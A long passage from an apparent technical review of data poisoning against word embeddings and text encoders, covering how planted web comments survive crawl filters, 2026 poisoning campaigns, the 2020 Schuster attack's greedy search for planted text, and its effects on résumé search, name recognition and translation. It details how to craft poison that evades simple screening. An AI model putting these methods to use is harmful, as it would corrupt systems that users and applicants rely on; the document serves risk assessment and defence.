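| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the final set, a number that was enough to plant a backdoor in one study of language models. Most of the 190,000 pages would have no comments, so an attacker who skipped them would need only about 6,300 comments.

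Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. The comparison is loose because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while 0.067% is a share of the finished dataset, which is much smaller. The 0.13% figure also assumes an attacker who posts on every page that has comments.

Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. Pages passed the filters 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with planted ones, a difference they did not consider significant. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, so a short comment has little effect on whether the page passes. Filters of this kind will rarely catch a planted comment on a good page.

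Some training teams also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed almost all strings of random characters, but 65.3% of documents with a planted claim that one product beats another kept the claim. Rewriting may therefore keep two words together while changing the words around them. The embedding method determines which of these matters more, and the tests did not include word vectors.

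Advertisements turned out not to be a way to plant training text. None of the more than one million advertising slots in the stored crawl held a text advertisement, because the browser fetches the advertisement after the page loads. Crawlers that run a full browser did no better at capturing advertisement text, since most advertisements sit in separate frames whose text doesn't become part of the page.

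### How far to trust the 0.13%

The first step probably overestimates how many pages an attacker can post on, because a page with comments may require an account, hold new comments for approval or block automated posting. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found forms that accept comments without an account on 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or about 23%. If the attacker could post only on those pages, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%. To avoid harming anyone, they tested posting only on their own installations of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with anonymous comments allowed.

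The later steps depend on which filters a team uses. Dolma 3 is only one pipeline, and the large AI companies run their own crawlers and filters. A team training word vectors might filter less than a language-model team. Without the quality classifier, the estimate would double to 0.28%. For a language with little text online, the English filter doesn't apply, and the same number of comments makes up a larger share of the total.

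Graf and colleagues also tested whether such text affects a model. They trained five small language models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models' preference for the favoured company rose by 3 to 21 percentage points. After further training on ordinary conversations, the rise in the largest model was only 2 to 3 points. They set the amount of poison directly, as a share of the training tokens, rather than deriving it from the 0.13%. The companies in each pair were also natural neighbours already, so the result is only weak evidence about unrelated words.

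### The poisoning campaigns of 2026

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, openly recruits website owners to poison AI training data. It gives them links to hide in their pages, and crawlers that follow the links receive a practically endless supply of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's website as saying "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore gives no figures for how many sites had joined and notes that AI companies might easily filter the material out.

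The Reddit forum r/poison (Reddit's spokesperson calls it r/poisonai) also dates from January and had 46,000 followers by August. Its members write absurd stories in the style of ordinary posts. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), for a time they got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Reddit considers the forum satire, so it has left it alone.

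The rabies story shows an effect on search, since a summary of this kind can repeat a new post without anyone retraining a model. Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who invented a ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters, put it on a personal website, and found leading chatbots repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite the title, search is the likely explanation, because that is too fast for retraining. Neither case is evidence that planted text changed a trained model.

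TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the campaigners' goal as feeding future systems bad material until those systems become less useful. None of these reports includes a measurement of a model trained on the campaigns' text. Poison Fountain targets the quality of code, and the forum targets what chatbots tell people. Neither tries to make particular words neighbours, as an attack on embeddings would. The rabies posts would increase how often "Trump" appears with "rabies" in any training text that included them, but "Trump" is such a common word that a few posts would hardly move its embedding.

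Commercial posting may matter more, because it repeatedly attaches product names to chosen topics. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that companies selling peptides have spammed Reddit's "biohackers" forum to influence the answers of ChatGPT and Google. They are targeting search results, but the posts may also end up in training sets, and the embeddings of new product names are among the easiest to move.

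Reddit has responded with its own AI detection, which Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) covers. The company says that users' exposure to spam has fallen by 20% and that it removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026). These figures don't measure how much spam remains in the copies that AI companies have already taken.

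### Comparing the sources

Licensed text, such as newswire archives and books, is the hardest place for an attacker to plant text because editors decide what gets published. An attacker could still get text in through a press release that a news agency reprints, and publishers rarely go back to clean up old archives.

User-submitted data includes résumés, reviews and support requests. A company that trains its own vectors on such text has a much smaller corpus than Wikipedia, so each submission has more influence on the vectors. *Humpty Dumpty* includes an example of this kind of poisoning, in which a résumé contains a made-up word. The table's ratings for licensed and user-submitted text are judgements, because the studies above measured only encyclopedias and the web.

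| Source | Ease of writing | Persistence | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | Easy for a few edits, hard for thousands | Minutes to hours for obvious vandalism, possibly years for plausible text; permanent in a snapshot | High: a public log shows the time and account of every edit |
| Web crawl | Easy on one's own site or through open comment forms | Until the owner removes it; permanent in a stored crawl | Good for the page's address and crawl date, poor for who wrote a comment |
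| Social media | Easy, but moderators and software remove some posts | Seconds to years, depending on moderation | Moderate: posts carry an account name, which may be fake |
| Licensed text | Hard without an editor's approval or access to the supplier | Long, because archives rarely change | High if the team keeps delivery records |
| User-submitted data | Easy for any customer or applicant | As long as the company keeps the record | High if the company links each text to an account, otherwise poor |

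## How far added text can move a word: the 2020 experiments

How far planted text moves a word depends on the amount of text and the words it contains. Schuster and colleagues measured this on a full copy of English Wikipedia. They took pairs of unrelated words, computed which extra co-occurrences would bring each pair together with the least added text, added short word sequences containing those co-occurrences, and retrained the embedding. With at most 1,250 added sequences per pair, the median rank of one word in the other's GloVe neighbour list went from about 192,000 to 2.

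### From a goal to added text

The attack starts with a desired distance between word vectors and then finds text to produce it. Let Δ be the added text. Schuster and colleagues define its size, |Δ|, as the number of added sequences or the number of times the most repeated word appears in them, whichever is larger. Let cos_Δ(s, t) be the cosine similarity of the source word s and the target word t after training on the original text plus Δ.

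An attacker who wants s among the r words closest to t has to solve

minimise |Δ| subject to cos_Δ(s, t) ≥ ⟨t⟩ᵣ

where ⟨t⟩ᵣ is the cosine between t and its r-th closest neighbour. An attacker who wants to move s towards the words in POS and away from those in NEG maximises the score J defined earlier, computed with cos_Δ, subject to |Δ| ≤ m, where m is the most text the attacker is prepared to add.

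Retraining the embeddings for every candidate text is infeasible, so the attacker replaces each cosine with the estimate from co-occurrence counts described earlier. The attacker can then search for one list of about 400,000 numbers rather than search through every possible text. Each number is the amount to add to the source word's count with one word in the vocabulary. Because the estimates are imprecise, an attacker with a rank goal aims somewhat above ⟨t⟩ᵣ to leave a safety margin.

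The program searches for the list that needs the least added text, starting with every entry at zero. At each step, it tries various increases to each entry and divides the estimated gain in closeness by the estimated amount of text the increase would take. It keeps the increase with the highest ratio and repeats until it reaches the goal or the limit on text. Since each step changes only one entry, updating the estimate takes a few operations rather than a new pass over the whole list.

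A separate program then turns the chosen counts into sequences of at most 11 words, and the victim trains an embedding on the combined text. Success depends on the cosine similarities and ranks in this retrained embedding, not on the estimates.

As in the "aspirin" example, many of the planted sequences may not contain the target word, so a defender who searches the training text for passages containing both words could miss most of the poison.

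### Why the search is greedy

Most optimisation in machine learning follows gradients. The program computes the slope of the objective and takes a small step in the steepest direction. This works badly here because each entry in the table behind the estimates has the form max(ln C − B, 0), where C is a count and B stands for the two words' bias terms.

Below the threshold, the entry and its slope are both 0, so the gradient doesn't show any benefit from adding text, even if ten additions would lift the entry well above the threshold. Most of an attacker's opportunities are of this kind, since most pairs of words never appear together. Above the threshold, the slope is 1/C, which falls quickly as the count C grows. At a count of 1, extrapolating from the slope gives a rise of 10 in the logarithm for ten more co-occurrences, but the actual rise is from ln 1 to ln 11, or about 2.4.

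The greedy search avoids both problems because it computes the effect of each whole increase instead of extrapolating from a slope. But it never reconsiders a choice, so an early increase could turn out to be a waste of text. Diminishing returns reduce that risk. If an addition's value can only shrink as others are made, one that looks poor now won't become valuable later, and the search loses little by ignoring it.

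A classic theorem guarantees that a greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best possible result if additions never do harm, never gain value as the search proceeds, and all require the same amount of text. The 2020 attack doesn't meet these conditions exactly. Some additions take more text than others, and the gains that Schuster and colleagues tracked occasionally grew, though they nearly always shrank or stayed level. Even if the attack met the conditions, the guarantee would apply to the estimate, not to the retrained vectors. The theorem helps explain why a simple search does well, but the evidence that it does comes from retraining.

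### Earlier attacks on graph embeddings

Two research groups had studied much the same problem in 2018, using networks instead of text. A graph embedding gives a vector to each node of a network, such as a person in a social network or a paper in a citation network. DeepWalk, a popular method, takes random walks from node to node, treats each walk as a sentence, and trains word2vec on the walks. Adding a link between two nodes therefore has much the same effect as planting text in which two words appear together.

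Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*, tried to raise or lower the similarity of a chosen pair of nodes. They did use gradients, but empty cells, which represent missing links, had no gradient, so they had to start each one at a small value such as 0.001.

To raise the similarity of a pair, their program mostly linked each node to the other's neighbours, which increased the pair's second-order proximity. It could also raise the similarity without changing either node's own links, by linking the neighbours of one to the neighbours of the other. When the attacker could add links to the two nodes, a much simpler rule did about as well as the optimised attack. The rule ranks the other nodes by a standard measure of importance to the pair, then links both nodes to the top-ranked ones. If the same is true of words, an attacker who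 can guess which contexts matter may not need to run an optimised attack.

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, came closer to the later attack on words. They treated DeepWalk as factorising a table of PMI values, derived a formula to estimate, without retraining, the effect of adding or removing any one link, and greedily picked the links with the largest effects. Across 20,000 candidate links in one citation network, the formula's estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the true change in the training objective, compared with 0.11 for a gradient method.

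They mainly aimed to damage embeddings rather than to create particular neighbours. In one test they tried to make a classifier mislabel each node in turn, using up to three more changes than the node had links. On average they succeeded for 78% of nodes, compared with 34% for random changes. Nodes with few links were the easiest to attack, just as rare words are easier to move than common ones.

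These attacks used small networks of about 1,000 to 4,000 nodes, and some changed several percent of all the links. They did not show whether an attacker could move a chosen word in a vocabulary of 400,000 by adding a tiny fraction more text to a corpus of billions of words.

### Results for 100 random word pairs

For the benchmark, Schuster and colleagues attacked their 100 random word pairs with the target as the only word in POS and with NEG empty. They tested GloVe, skip-gram and CBOW (continuous bag of words). CBOW is the other word2vec method and predicts a word from the words around it. The table gives the median rank of one word in the other's neighbour list.

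| Algorithm | No attack | Up to 1,250 sequences | Up to 2,500 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 192,073 | 2 | – |
| Skip-gram | 182,550 | 37 | 10 |
| CBOW | 219,691 | 204 | 26 |

With GloVe, 72 of the 100 pairs ended up in the top 10. With a sample this small, the share for all such pairs could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 80%. Even at 62%, an attacker who could get this much text into the training set would succeed more often than not.

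The paper's text gives the ranks after the attacks as 2 to a few dozen, which leaves out CBOW's rank of 204 at the smaller limit. One likely reason for CBOW's resistance is that Levy and Goldberg's equation describes skip-gram, so the estimates are less reliable for CBOW. Doubling the added text brought CBOW's median rank to 26, so the attack can still work on CBOW but needs more text.

How much a rank of 37 matters depends on the system that uses the embedding. A search engine that expands each query with the five closest words would never use the planted neighbour. A classifier that takes whole vectors as input could still be affected, because the source word's vector now lies in a different region.

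A word's rank can improve a lot even as its gains in cosine similarity shrink. Around rank 200, many words have nearly the same cosine similarity to the target, so a small increase moves the word past dozens of them.

The planted text amounted to less than one word for every 100,000 in the 2018 copy of English Wikipedia used here. At 11 words each, the 1,250 sequences contain at most 13,750 words, while Pennington and colleagues counted 1.6 billion tokens in a smaller copy from 2014.

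Poisoning even 0.001% of the corpus can be dangerous, however, because the danger depends on the planted share of the source word's own appearances. If a word occurs 5,000 times in the genuine text and 1,250 times in the planted text, a fifth of its appearances are planted. For a word with only 100 genuine appearances, 1,250 planted ones bring the share to over 90%.

### What the attacker has to know

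In the main benchmark, the attacker has the victim's text and knows the training method. Schuster and colleagues also tested attackers who knew less.

An attacker with a random 10% sample of Wikipedia did about as well as one with the full text. This is probably because the count for nearly every common word pair in the sample is about a tenth of its full value, which lowers its logarithm by about 2.3, and the bias terms can absorb a constant shift. The estimates are less accurate for rare pairs, many of which disappear from the sample altogether, but an attacker mostly needs to know which words usually surround the target, and a tenth of Wikipedia is enough to show that. Keeping the exact training text secret is therefore weak protection if the text resembles something public.

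Not knowing the algorithm hurt the attacker more. When the researchers computed the added text for one algorithm and trained the embedding with another, the median ranks in two tests were 110 and 152. The words still moved very far from their starting ranks, but a typical pair didn't reach the top 10. The algorithms weight first-order proximity differently, which probably explains part of the drop in effectiveness.

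The attacks on graphs also transferred to other models. Bojchevski and Günnemann used their formula for DeepWalk to choose 500 links, about 6% of the total, to remove from a citation network. When they trained other models on the damaged network, accuracy at classifying nodes (measured by F1 score) fell by 4.7 points for the skip-gram version of DeepWalk, 3.5 points for the related method node2vec, and 2.3 points for a graph neural network, which isn't a word2vec method. Choosing an unusual algorithm may make an attack harder, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

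### Deleting text as well as adding it

An attacker could also remove or reword existing sentences on a site such as Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues tested whether this would help, using three word pairs from the slogans in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*: war and peace, freedom and slavery, and ignorance and strength. They ran the search with additions only, and again with deletions allowed.

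They write that deletions gave a slight advantage, but in their results table the scores with deletions are equal to those without, or slightly lower. The paper reports only estimates from counts for this test, not retrained distances, and two of its tables are inconsistent about which estimate was used. The test therefore supports only the conclusion that the search found no useful role for deletions in three pairs of common words.

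The logarithm makes this result plausible. In the earlier example, the common word "aspirin" had 2,000 co-occurrences with each of two medical words, and 20 planted co-occurrences with each musical word gave it a cosine of 0.44 with "violin". If the attacker also deleted half of the medical co-occurrences, 1,000 for each word, the cosine would rise only to 0.48. Planting 20 more co-occurrences with each musical word instead would raise it to 0.51 with far less work. A rare word has fewer genuine sentences, so deleting most of them is more realistic, but additions already move rare words easily.

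Experiments on graphs give mixed evidence about whether adding links does more damage than deleting them. Sun and colleagues measured how well DeepWalk vectors could be used to tell real links from false ones in a citation network. The score fell from 0.917 to 0.503, roughly the level of guessing, when they added 300 links, but only to 0.835 when they deleted 300. Bojchevski and Günnemann found that removing links did more harm than adding them when they attacked the prediction of particular links. Deletion is more powerful in a small network than in a large body of text, because a node with five links loses a fifth of them with one deletion.

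Fendley and colleagues say poisoning by deletion is also understudied in language models. Evidence from three word pairs, without retraining, is not enough to rule out deletion attacks on embeddings, especially if a few pages that an attacker can edit supply a large share of a word's genuine contexts.

### What the benchmark leaves open

Schuster and colleagues simulated the insertion of text by putting the planted sequences straight into the training file, so all of them remained in the training data. Each sequence had its own line, which kept its words from co-occurring with anything outside it. In a real article or comment, the words before and after the planted text would fall inside the context window and add co-occurrence counts the attacker didn't want. The sequences were also more like lists of words than sentences. The section on screening covers how well filters catch them.

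To get 1,250 sequences into a real training set, an attacker who put one in each web comment would have to post about 31,500 comments, based on the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured. That is too many to post by hand, but spam software could do it. Moving a rare word would take far fewer sequences. The benchmark's random pairs of common words were a hard case, since an attacker can often choose an obscure or invented source word.

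The order of the training text also matters for word2vec, which reads the file from start to finish. Schuster and colleagues noticed that their attack worked much better when the planted text came last, but they shuffled the lines rather than use this advantage. A team that trains word2vec on text in date order, with the newest at the end, may therefore be more exposed than the benchmark suggests, and shuffling the lines first is an easy precaution.

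Wikipedia has grown since 2018, which should make established words harder to move. In the "aspirin" example, the number of planted co-occurrences needed for a given cosine grows almost in proportion to the word's genuine counts, so twice as much genuine text would roughly double that number. The training method has hardly changed. Carlson and colleagues kept GloVe's original weighting for their 2024 vectors and used a window of 10 words.

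The extra text gives new words little protection against poisoning. Carlson and colleagues included the Gigaword newswire collection twice, to balance the growth of Wikipedia, and it made up about 74% of the training text by size. But its articles date from 1994 to 2010, so for a drug or company first named after 2010, only Wikipedia can supply genuine contexts to offset the poison. A word had to appear at least 20 times to get a vector in this set. This threshold excludes stray typing errors and very small attacks, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can plant hundreds of sequences.

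For their larger set, Carlson and colleagues used 5% of the Common Crawl text in their source collection, Dolma, but all of its Reddit text, which supplied 68.9 billion tokens. To get 1,250 planted sequences into the training file, an attacker would have had to place about 25,000 in Dolma's Common Crawl text, but only 1,250 in its Reddit text. Randomly sampling 5% of open web text therefore multiplies the number of sequences an attacker must plant by 20, but it also reduces the number of genuine contexts for rare words by the same factor.

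No other group appears to have published a repeat of the 100-pair benchmark. The nearest later experiment is by Marulli, Verde and Campanile (2021), in *Exploring Data and Model Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning-Based NLP Systems*. They inserted five rare Italian words into about 10,000 sentences across a quarter of a collection of 19,927 court documents, and trained CBOW vectors with Facebook's fastText program. They modelled their attack on the one in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, in which the attacker overwrites a vector directly, but they retrained on altered text.

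The experiment by Marulli and colleagues doesn't test the 2020 findings, because it was designed to plant a trigger. They also changed the labels used to train a system that finds names and other private details, so the system's errors could come from the labels, the vectors or both. The evidence that about a thousand short sequences can make two unrelated common words neighbours therefore comes from a single study of static embeddings. That study was careful, with vectors retrained for all three algorithms. Carlson and colleagues have since documented the data versions, settings and random seeds behind their vectors, so anyone who wants to repeat the test has a current embedding to attack.

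## What happens to search, name recognition and translation when a word has moved

A team that downloads word vectors usually trains its own system on its own labelled data. Checking that data carefully doesn't protect the system if one of the vectors is in the wrong place. Schuster and colleagues put poisoned embeddings into a résumé search engine, a program that finds names in tweets, and a word-for-word translator. In all three, the moved word caused the errors they intended, although they planted nothing in the data that the systems' builders would supply.

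The attacker only needs to know that the search engine adds neighbours to queries or, for name recognition, that company names tend to lie near each other.

### Résumé search

The first test carries out the résumé attack described earlier. Planted text makes a made-up string the closest neighbour of a skill term, so the search engine adds the string to every query containing that term. In the résumé, the string could pass for a social media handle.

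Search engine scoring strengthens the attack because a match on a rare word counts for more than a match on a common one. In a simple version of this weighting, a word that occurs in n of N documents has a weight of ln(N/n). Among 2,000 résumés, a skill term found in 200 would have a weight of ln 10, or about 2.3, while a made-up string found in only one would have a weight of ln 2,000, or about 7.6. The made-up string can therefore add more to a résumé's score than the skill the recruiter asked for.

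Schuster and colleagues collected about 2,000 résumés and 700 job titles from a cybersecurity mailing list and used the titles as queries. They attacked 18 words that were common in the queries, such as "iOS", "Python", "devops" and "analyst". For each word, they picked 20 résumés that contained it and added a copy of each to the collection, giving every copy its own made-up string. They ran the searches in Elasticsearch, a widely used search program, with embeddings trained on Wikipedia plus the planted text.

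With GloVe, the made-up string became the closest neighbour of 17 of the 18 words (94.4%), and the successful attacks took 661 sequences on average. With skip-gram, it became the closest neighbour of only 7 words (38.9%), with an average of 215 sequences. These figures exaggerate the difference between the algorithms, because the skip-gram attacks used about a third as much text. A smaller attack on GloVe, with an average of 211 sequences, succeeded for 11 words (61.1%). With skip-gram, the string was among the five closest neighbours of 11 words, which is enough for an attacker if the search engine adds five neighbours per word.

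The next table shows how the median rank of the attacker's résumé changed when the planting succeeded.

| Neighbours added per query word | Query is the skill term alone | Query is the full job title |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 → 1 | 103 → 6 |
| 3 | 103 → 5 | 108 → 10 |
| 5 | 107 → 10 | 111 → 14 |

With ten results to a page, most of these changes move the résumé from around the tenth page to the first. Adding more neighbours weakens the effect, probably because the genuine neighbours bring in other résumés that compete with the attacker's. But it also makes the attacker's task easier, since the string no longer has to be the closest neighbour.

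All the chosen résumés contained the skill term, so the experiment measured how far an attacker can raise the ranking of a résumé that would match the query without the attack. A résumé without the term would also match the widened query, but it would probably rank lower.

An applicant could instead add a genuine neighbour of the skill term to the résumé, such as "Android" for "iOS", without poisoning anything. Schuster and colleagues tested this, and the poisoning attack achieved ranks about 2.5 times better on average. With poisoning, the applicant also doesn't have to claim a skill that an interviewer might ask about.

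### Company names in tweets

Name recognition software finds the names in a text and labels each one as a person, place, company or other type. Word vectors help most with names that did not appear in the labelled training data. If a new name's vector lies near those of known companies, the software tends to label it as a company.

To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained GloVe on about 45 million English tweets from October 2018. They used Flair, a software library for language tasks, to train two recognisers on a public set of labelled social media posts. One used only the word vectors, while the other also used the characters in each word and a contextual embedding supplied with Flair, which the attack did not affect.

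The targets were about 65 one-word company names that the training data never labelled as companies. The planted text moved each name towards the five most common place names in the training data and away from the five companies closest to it. The amount of planted text depended on how often the name already occurred in the tweets, up to 2,500 sequences (5,000 in the largest attack).

| Planted sequences, relative to the name's own occurrences | All features: labelled company | All features: labelled place | Vectors only: labelled company | Vectors only: labelled place |
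|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Up to 1/40 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Up to 1/4 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Up to 1/2 | 6 | 19 | 1 | 22 |

The largest attack reduced the number of company names found by the better recogniser from 12 to 6. At that size, up to a third of a name's appearances in the combined text were planted. An attack at a fortieth of the name's occurrences had no visible effect on this recogniser, and the changes of one name in the other recogniser's results could easily be chance.

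Even without an attack, the better recogniser found only 12 of the 65 or so companies. The attack raised the number of false place labels from 4 to 19, an increase more than twice as large as the drop in correct company labels. So at least nine of the names newly labelled as places were ones the clean system had not recognised as companies. Checking only the names the system used to get right would miss these errors.

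Schuster and colleagues also ran the attack in reverse, to make an unknown company easier to recognise. They invented the word "evilcorporation" and planted text to give it a vector. They write that they moved it towards place names, but their parameter table lists the five most common companies in the training data instead. The table is almost certainly right, because moving the word towards places would not make it easier to recognise as a company.

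The researchers gave the real company names in the test data the vector of the invented word "evilcorporation", because testing the word itself would have let the letters of "corporation" influence the better recogniser. With the vector for unknown words, that recogniser identified 7 names as companies. With the planted vector, it identified 13 after 250 sequences and 25 after 2,500. The recogniser that used only vectors identified 0, 8 and 18 under the same three conditions. A new company could use poisoning to become more visible to software that counts mentions of companies.

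The recognisers' F1 score combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of real names found. Each attack changed it by less than 0.01 for the better recogniser and less than 0.03 for the other, sometimes upwards, so a test of overall accuracy would not have detected either attack.

### Word-for-word translation

A program can translate single words by lining up the embeddings of two languages. Suppose x is the vector of an English word and y the vector of its Spanish translation. From a few thousand known pairs, the program learns a matrix W that makes Wx as close as possible to y, usually by minimising

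Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

where the sum runs over the known pairs. To translate another word, it multiplies the word's vector by W and takes the closest Spanish word.

Many programs restrict W to rotations and reflections, which leave the angles between vectors unchanged. For two English words with vectors x₁ and x₂, this means

(Wx₁) · (Wx₂) = x₁ · x₂

so two words that are close in English stay close after the move into Spanish. If planted text brings a made-up word next to "cat", the program will probably translate both words as "gato". The same planted text should work for any other language, because the attacker changes only the English embedding.

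Schuster and colleagues tried this with 50 English target words, each paired with a made-up word, and ready-made embeddings for Spanish, German and Italian. They learned W from 5,000 known pairs using MUSE, a public toolkit. They counted an attack as successful if the made-up word received the target's translation, and reported the success rate among targets that the program translated correctly.

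| Language | Targets translated correctly | Attack success among those | Success when the ten closest words count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82% | 72% | 85% |
| German | 76% | 51% | 64% |
| Italian | 69% | 58% | 78% |

The attack succeeded for about 59% of all targets in Spanish, 39% in German and 40% in Italian (the product of the first two columns). Schuster and colleagues write that better translation models allow more successful attacks. The Spanish result fits this, but the German model was more accurate than the Italian one and the attack did about equally well on both. There were only about 50 words per language, so small differences could be due to chance.

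### Does the system use neighbours directly?

Systems that use a word's neighbours directly are most at risk, because a planted neighbour can affect the result without any further training step. An assessor should find out how many neighbours the system uses, how much weight it gives them, and whether anyone checks them before use.

Search engines now have other ways to widen queries. *Query Expansion in the Age of Pre-trained and Large Language Models* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes systems that use contextual encoders to choose terms and others that search with a sample answer written by a language model. *InfiniSearch* (2026) describes a system that asks a language model for five alternatives to each key term in a query. Such a system has no fixed neighbour list to poison. But Li and colleagues report that traditional methods, including those based on words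 occurring together, remain widely used as baselines and as parts of modern systems. They describe expansion as weighting terms as well as adding them. Giving added terms less weight than the user's own would probably have weakened the résumé attack, though the 2020 experiments didn't test this.

A 2022 conference talk, *Word2Vec model to generate synonyms on the fly in Apache Lucene*, proposed that Lucene, the search library Elasticsearch is built on, take synonyms from word2vec instead of a handwritten list. This saves work, but it also removes the step at which a person would notice an odd synonym.

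*Improving Ad matching via Cluster-Adaptive Keyword Expansion and Relevance tuning* (2025) describes how eBay expands the set of keywords that sellers choose for their advertisements. The system finds each keyword's nearest neighbours among vectors from a small BERT-type encoder, which eBay fine-tuned on its own product titles. Sellers write those titles, so people who might profit from a planted neighbour also write some of the training text. The success rates of attacks on the older GloVe and skip-gram embeddings don't apply to eBay's encoder, because it learned through contrastive training. The system also has a similarity threshold and a separate relevance model, either of which might stop a bad match.

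Researchers also use neighbours directly, to include misspellings and synonyms in word counts. Schutte, Karell and Barrett (2025), in *Online speech and communal conflict*, studied whether certain religious hashtags on the Indian social network Koo preceded attacks on minorities. They used a word embedding to find other spellings and synonyms of the hashtags to count. Anyone with an account could post on Koo, so in principle someone could have planted an unrelated hashtag and distorted the counts. In such work, poisoning would produce a wrong measurement, which is harder to notice than a strange search result.

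Hospital research uses a safer version of the same method. To find mentions of asthma symptoms in medical records, Xie, Zeiger and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Asthma-Related Symptoms From Electronic Health Records*, looked up the 100 words closest to each symptom term in a word2vec model, then picked out the synonyms and misspellings by hand. They trained the model on records from a single healthcare provider, Kaiser Permanente Southern California. Outsiders can't edit those records, although the records include messages from patients. *Developing electronic health records as a source of real-world data* describes much the same technique for veterinary records, using a skip-gram model trained on a million clinical narratives.

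Translation by nearest neighbour is now used mostly in research. Much of the work on bilingual word lists still relies on MUSE and its fastText embeddings for 30 languages, according to *Comparable Corpora* (2025). *TokAlign++* (2026) applies the idea to a new task, matching the tokens of one language model's vocabulary with those of another.

### Does the system retrain the vectors?

A team that uses word vectors as the first layer of a model can keep them fixed or let them change during training. If they are fixed, a misplaced word stays where the poisoned text put it. If they can change, training on labelled data may move the word back, but only if the word occurs in that data, because in an ordinary embedding layer a training example changes only the vectors of the words it contains.

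An assessor should place only limited reliance on retraining, because it does not change the vectors of words missing from a team's labelled data, and teams download vectors largely to handle those words. These words also tend to be rare or new, which makes them the easiest to move. Schuster and colleagues did not compare fixed vectors with retrained ones, so there is no measurement of how much retraining helps with words that occur in the labelled data.

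Both designs are in current use. *myNER* (2025), a study of name recognition in Burmese, tested fastText vectors in both. *Effective vocabulary expansion of multilingual language models for extremely low-resource languages* (2026) uses fastText vectors for languages such as Manx and North Sami to add words to a multilingual BERT model, which is then trained further. That training could correct a misplaced word if the word is common enough in the text, but the same number of planted sentences also has more effect in languages with so little text.

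### Does the system have other features to fall back on?

The tweet experiment gives the only direct evidence on this, and it is mixed. After the largest attack, the recogniser with extra features still found 6 companies, while the one with only vectors found 1. But the extra features hardly reduced the false place labels, which rose to 19 with them and 22 without. It is easier to tell from a word's characters and context that it is a name than to tell what kind of name it is, which may explain why the recogniser still depended on the poisoned vector for the type.

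An assessor should therefore check what information the other features give the system about the particular error an attacker would want. The assessor should also check where those features come from, because a contextual embedding trained on the same public text might carry some of the same poison. The contextual embedding in this experiment was clean.

Replacing static vectors altogether removes this particular weakness and usually improves accuracy. *Evaluating Embedding Frameworks for Scientific Domain* (2025) found that BERT and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, recognised names better than word2vec and fastText, even when the static vectors came from scientific text and the task was scientific. The popular library spaCy offers a RoBERTa-based model alongside models that need less computing power, and *Custom Named Entity Recognition and Topic Classification for Global Health Publications*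 (2026) describes these lighter models as relying on static word embeddings. Whether a system that uses spaCy is exposed therefore depends on which model its builders chose.

GloVe also still appears in medical research. *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (2025) compares it with four BERT-type embeddings for finding harmful events in hospital records, using the same Flair library as the 2020 test. Carlson and colleagues consider static vectors still valuable where data or computing power is scarce, or where people need to understand how a model works. The first two settings deserve particular attention from an assessor because a system built under those limits is less likely to have a second source of evidence about a word.

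## Poisoning the vectors of phrases, sentences and medical concepts

Using a sentence encoder avoids the attacks on GloVe and word2vec, but an encoder's vectors also depend on its training data. Most encoders learn from pairs of texts, and false pairs can give unrelated phrases similar vectors, much as planted co-occurrences do in GloVe. Medical knowledge graphs store links between drugs, genes and diseases that software has extracted from research papers, so a single fake abstract can add a false link.

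In some published experiments, the attacker only adds training data. In others, the attacker trains and publishes the encoder, so a team that downloads it would be exposed even after screening its own training text.

### How contrastive training learns from pairs

Contrastive training usually minimises a quantity called the InfoNCE loss. Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, write it for text embeddings as

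loss = −ln( e^(p·q/τ) / (e^(p·q/τ) + Σ e^(p·q′/τ)) )

Here p is the vector of a text and q is the vector of its partner. The sum runs over the vectors q′ of texts that don't belong with p, which are usually the other texts in the batch. If every vector has length 1, each dot product is a cosine similarity. The temperature τ is a positive number, and lowering it makes small differences in cosine similarity count more.

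The fraction is the probability the encoder assigns to the right partner among all the candidates. If p is much closer to q than to the other texts, the fraction is near 1 and the loss is near 0. If another text is closer, the loss is large. Training adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the average loss, which moves p towards q and away from the other texts.

The formula takes the pairing as given, so an encoder learns from a false pair in the same way as from a genuine one.

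### A worked example: "garden hose" and "tax refund"

Suppose 100 training pairs contain the phrase "garden hose". Its partner is "lawn sprinkler" in n of them and "tax refund" in the other m, which an attacker planted. When one of these two phrases is the partner, the other is the only wrong candidate. Suppose too that many other pairs keep the vector for "lawn sprinkler" at (1, 0) and the vector for "tax refund" at (0, 1), so only the vector for "garden hose" can move.

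Let g be the cosine of "garden hose" with "lawn sprinkler" minus its cosine with "tax refund". The total loss is

−n ln σ(g/τ) − m ln σ(−g/τ)

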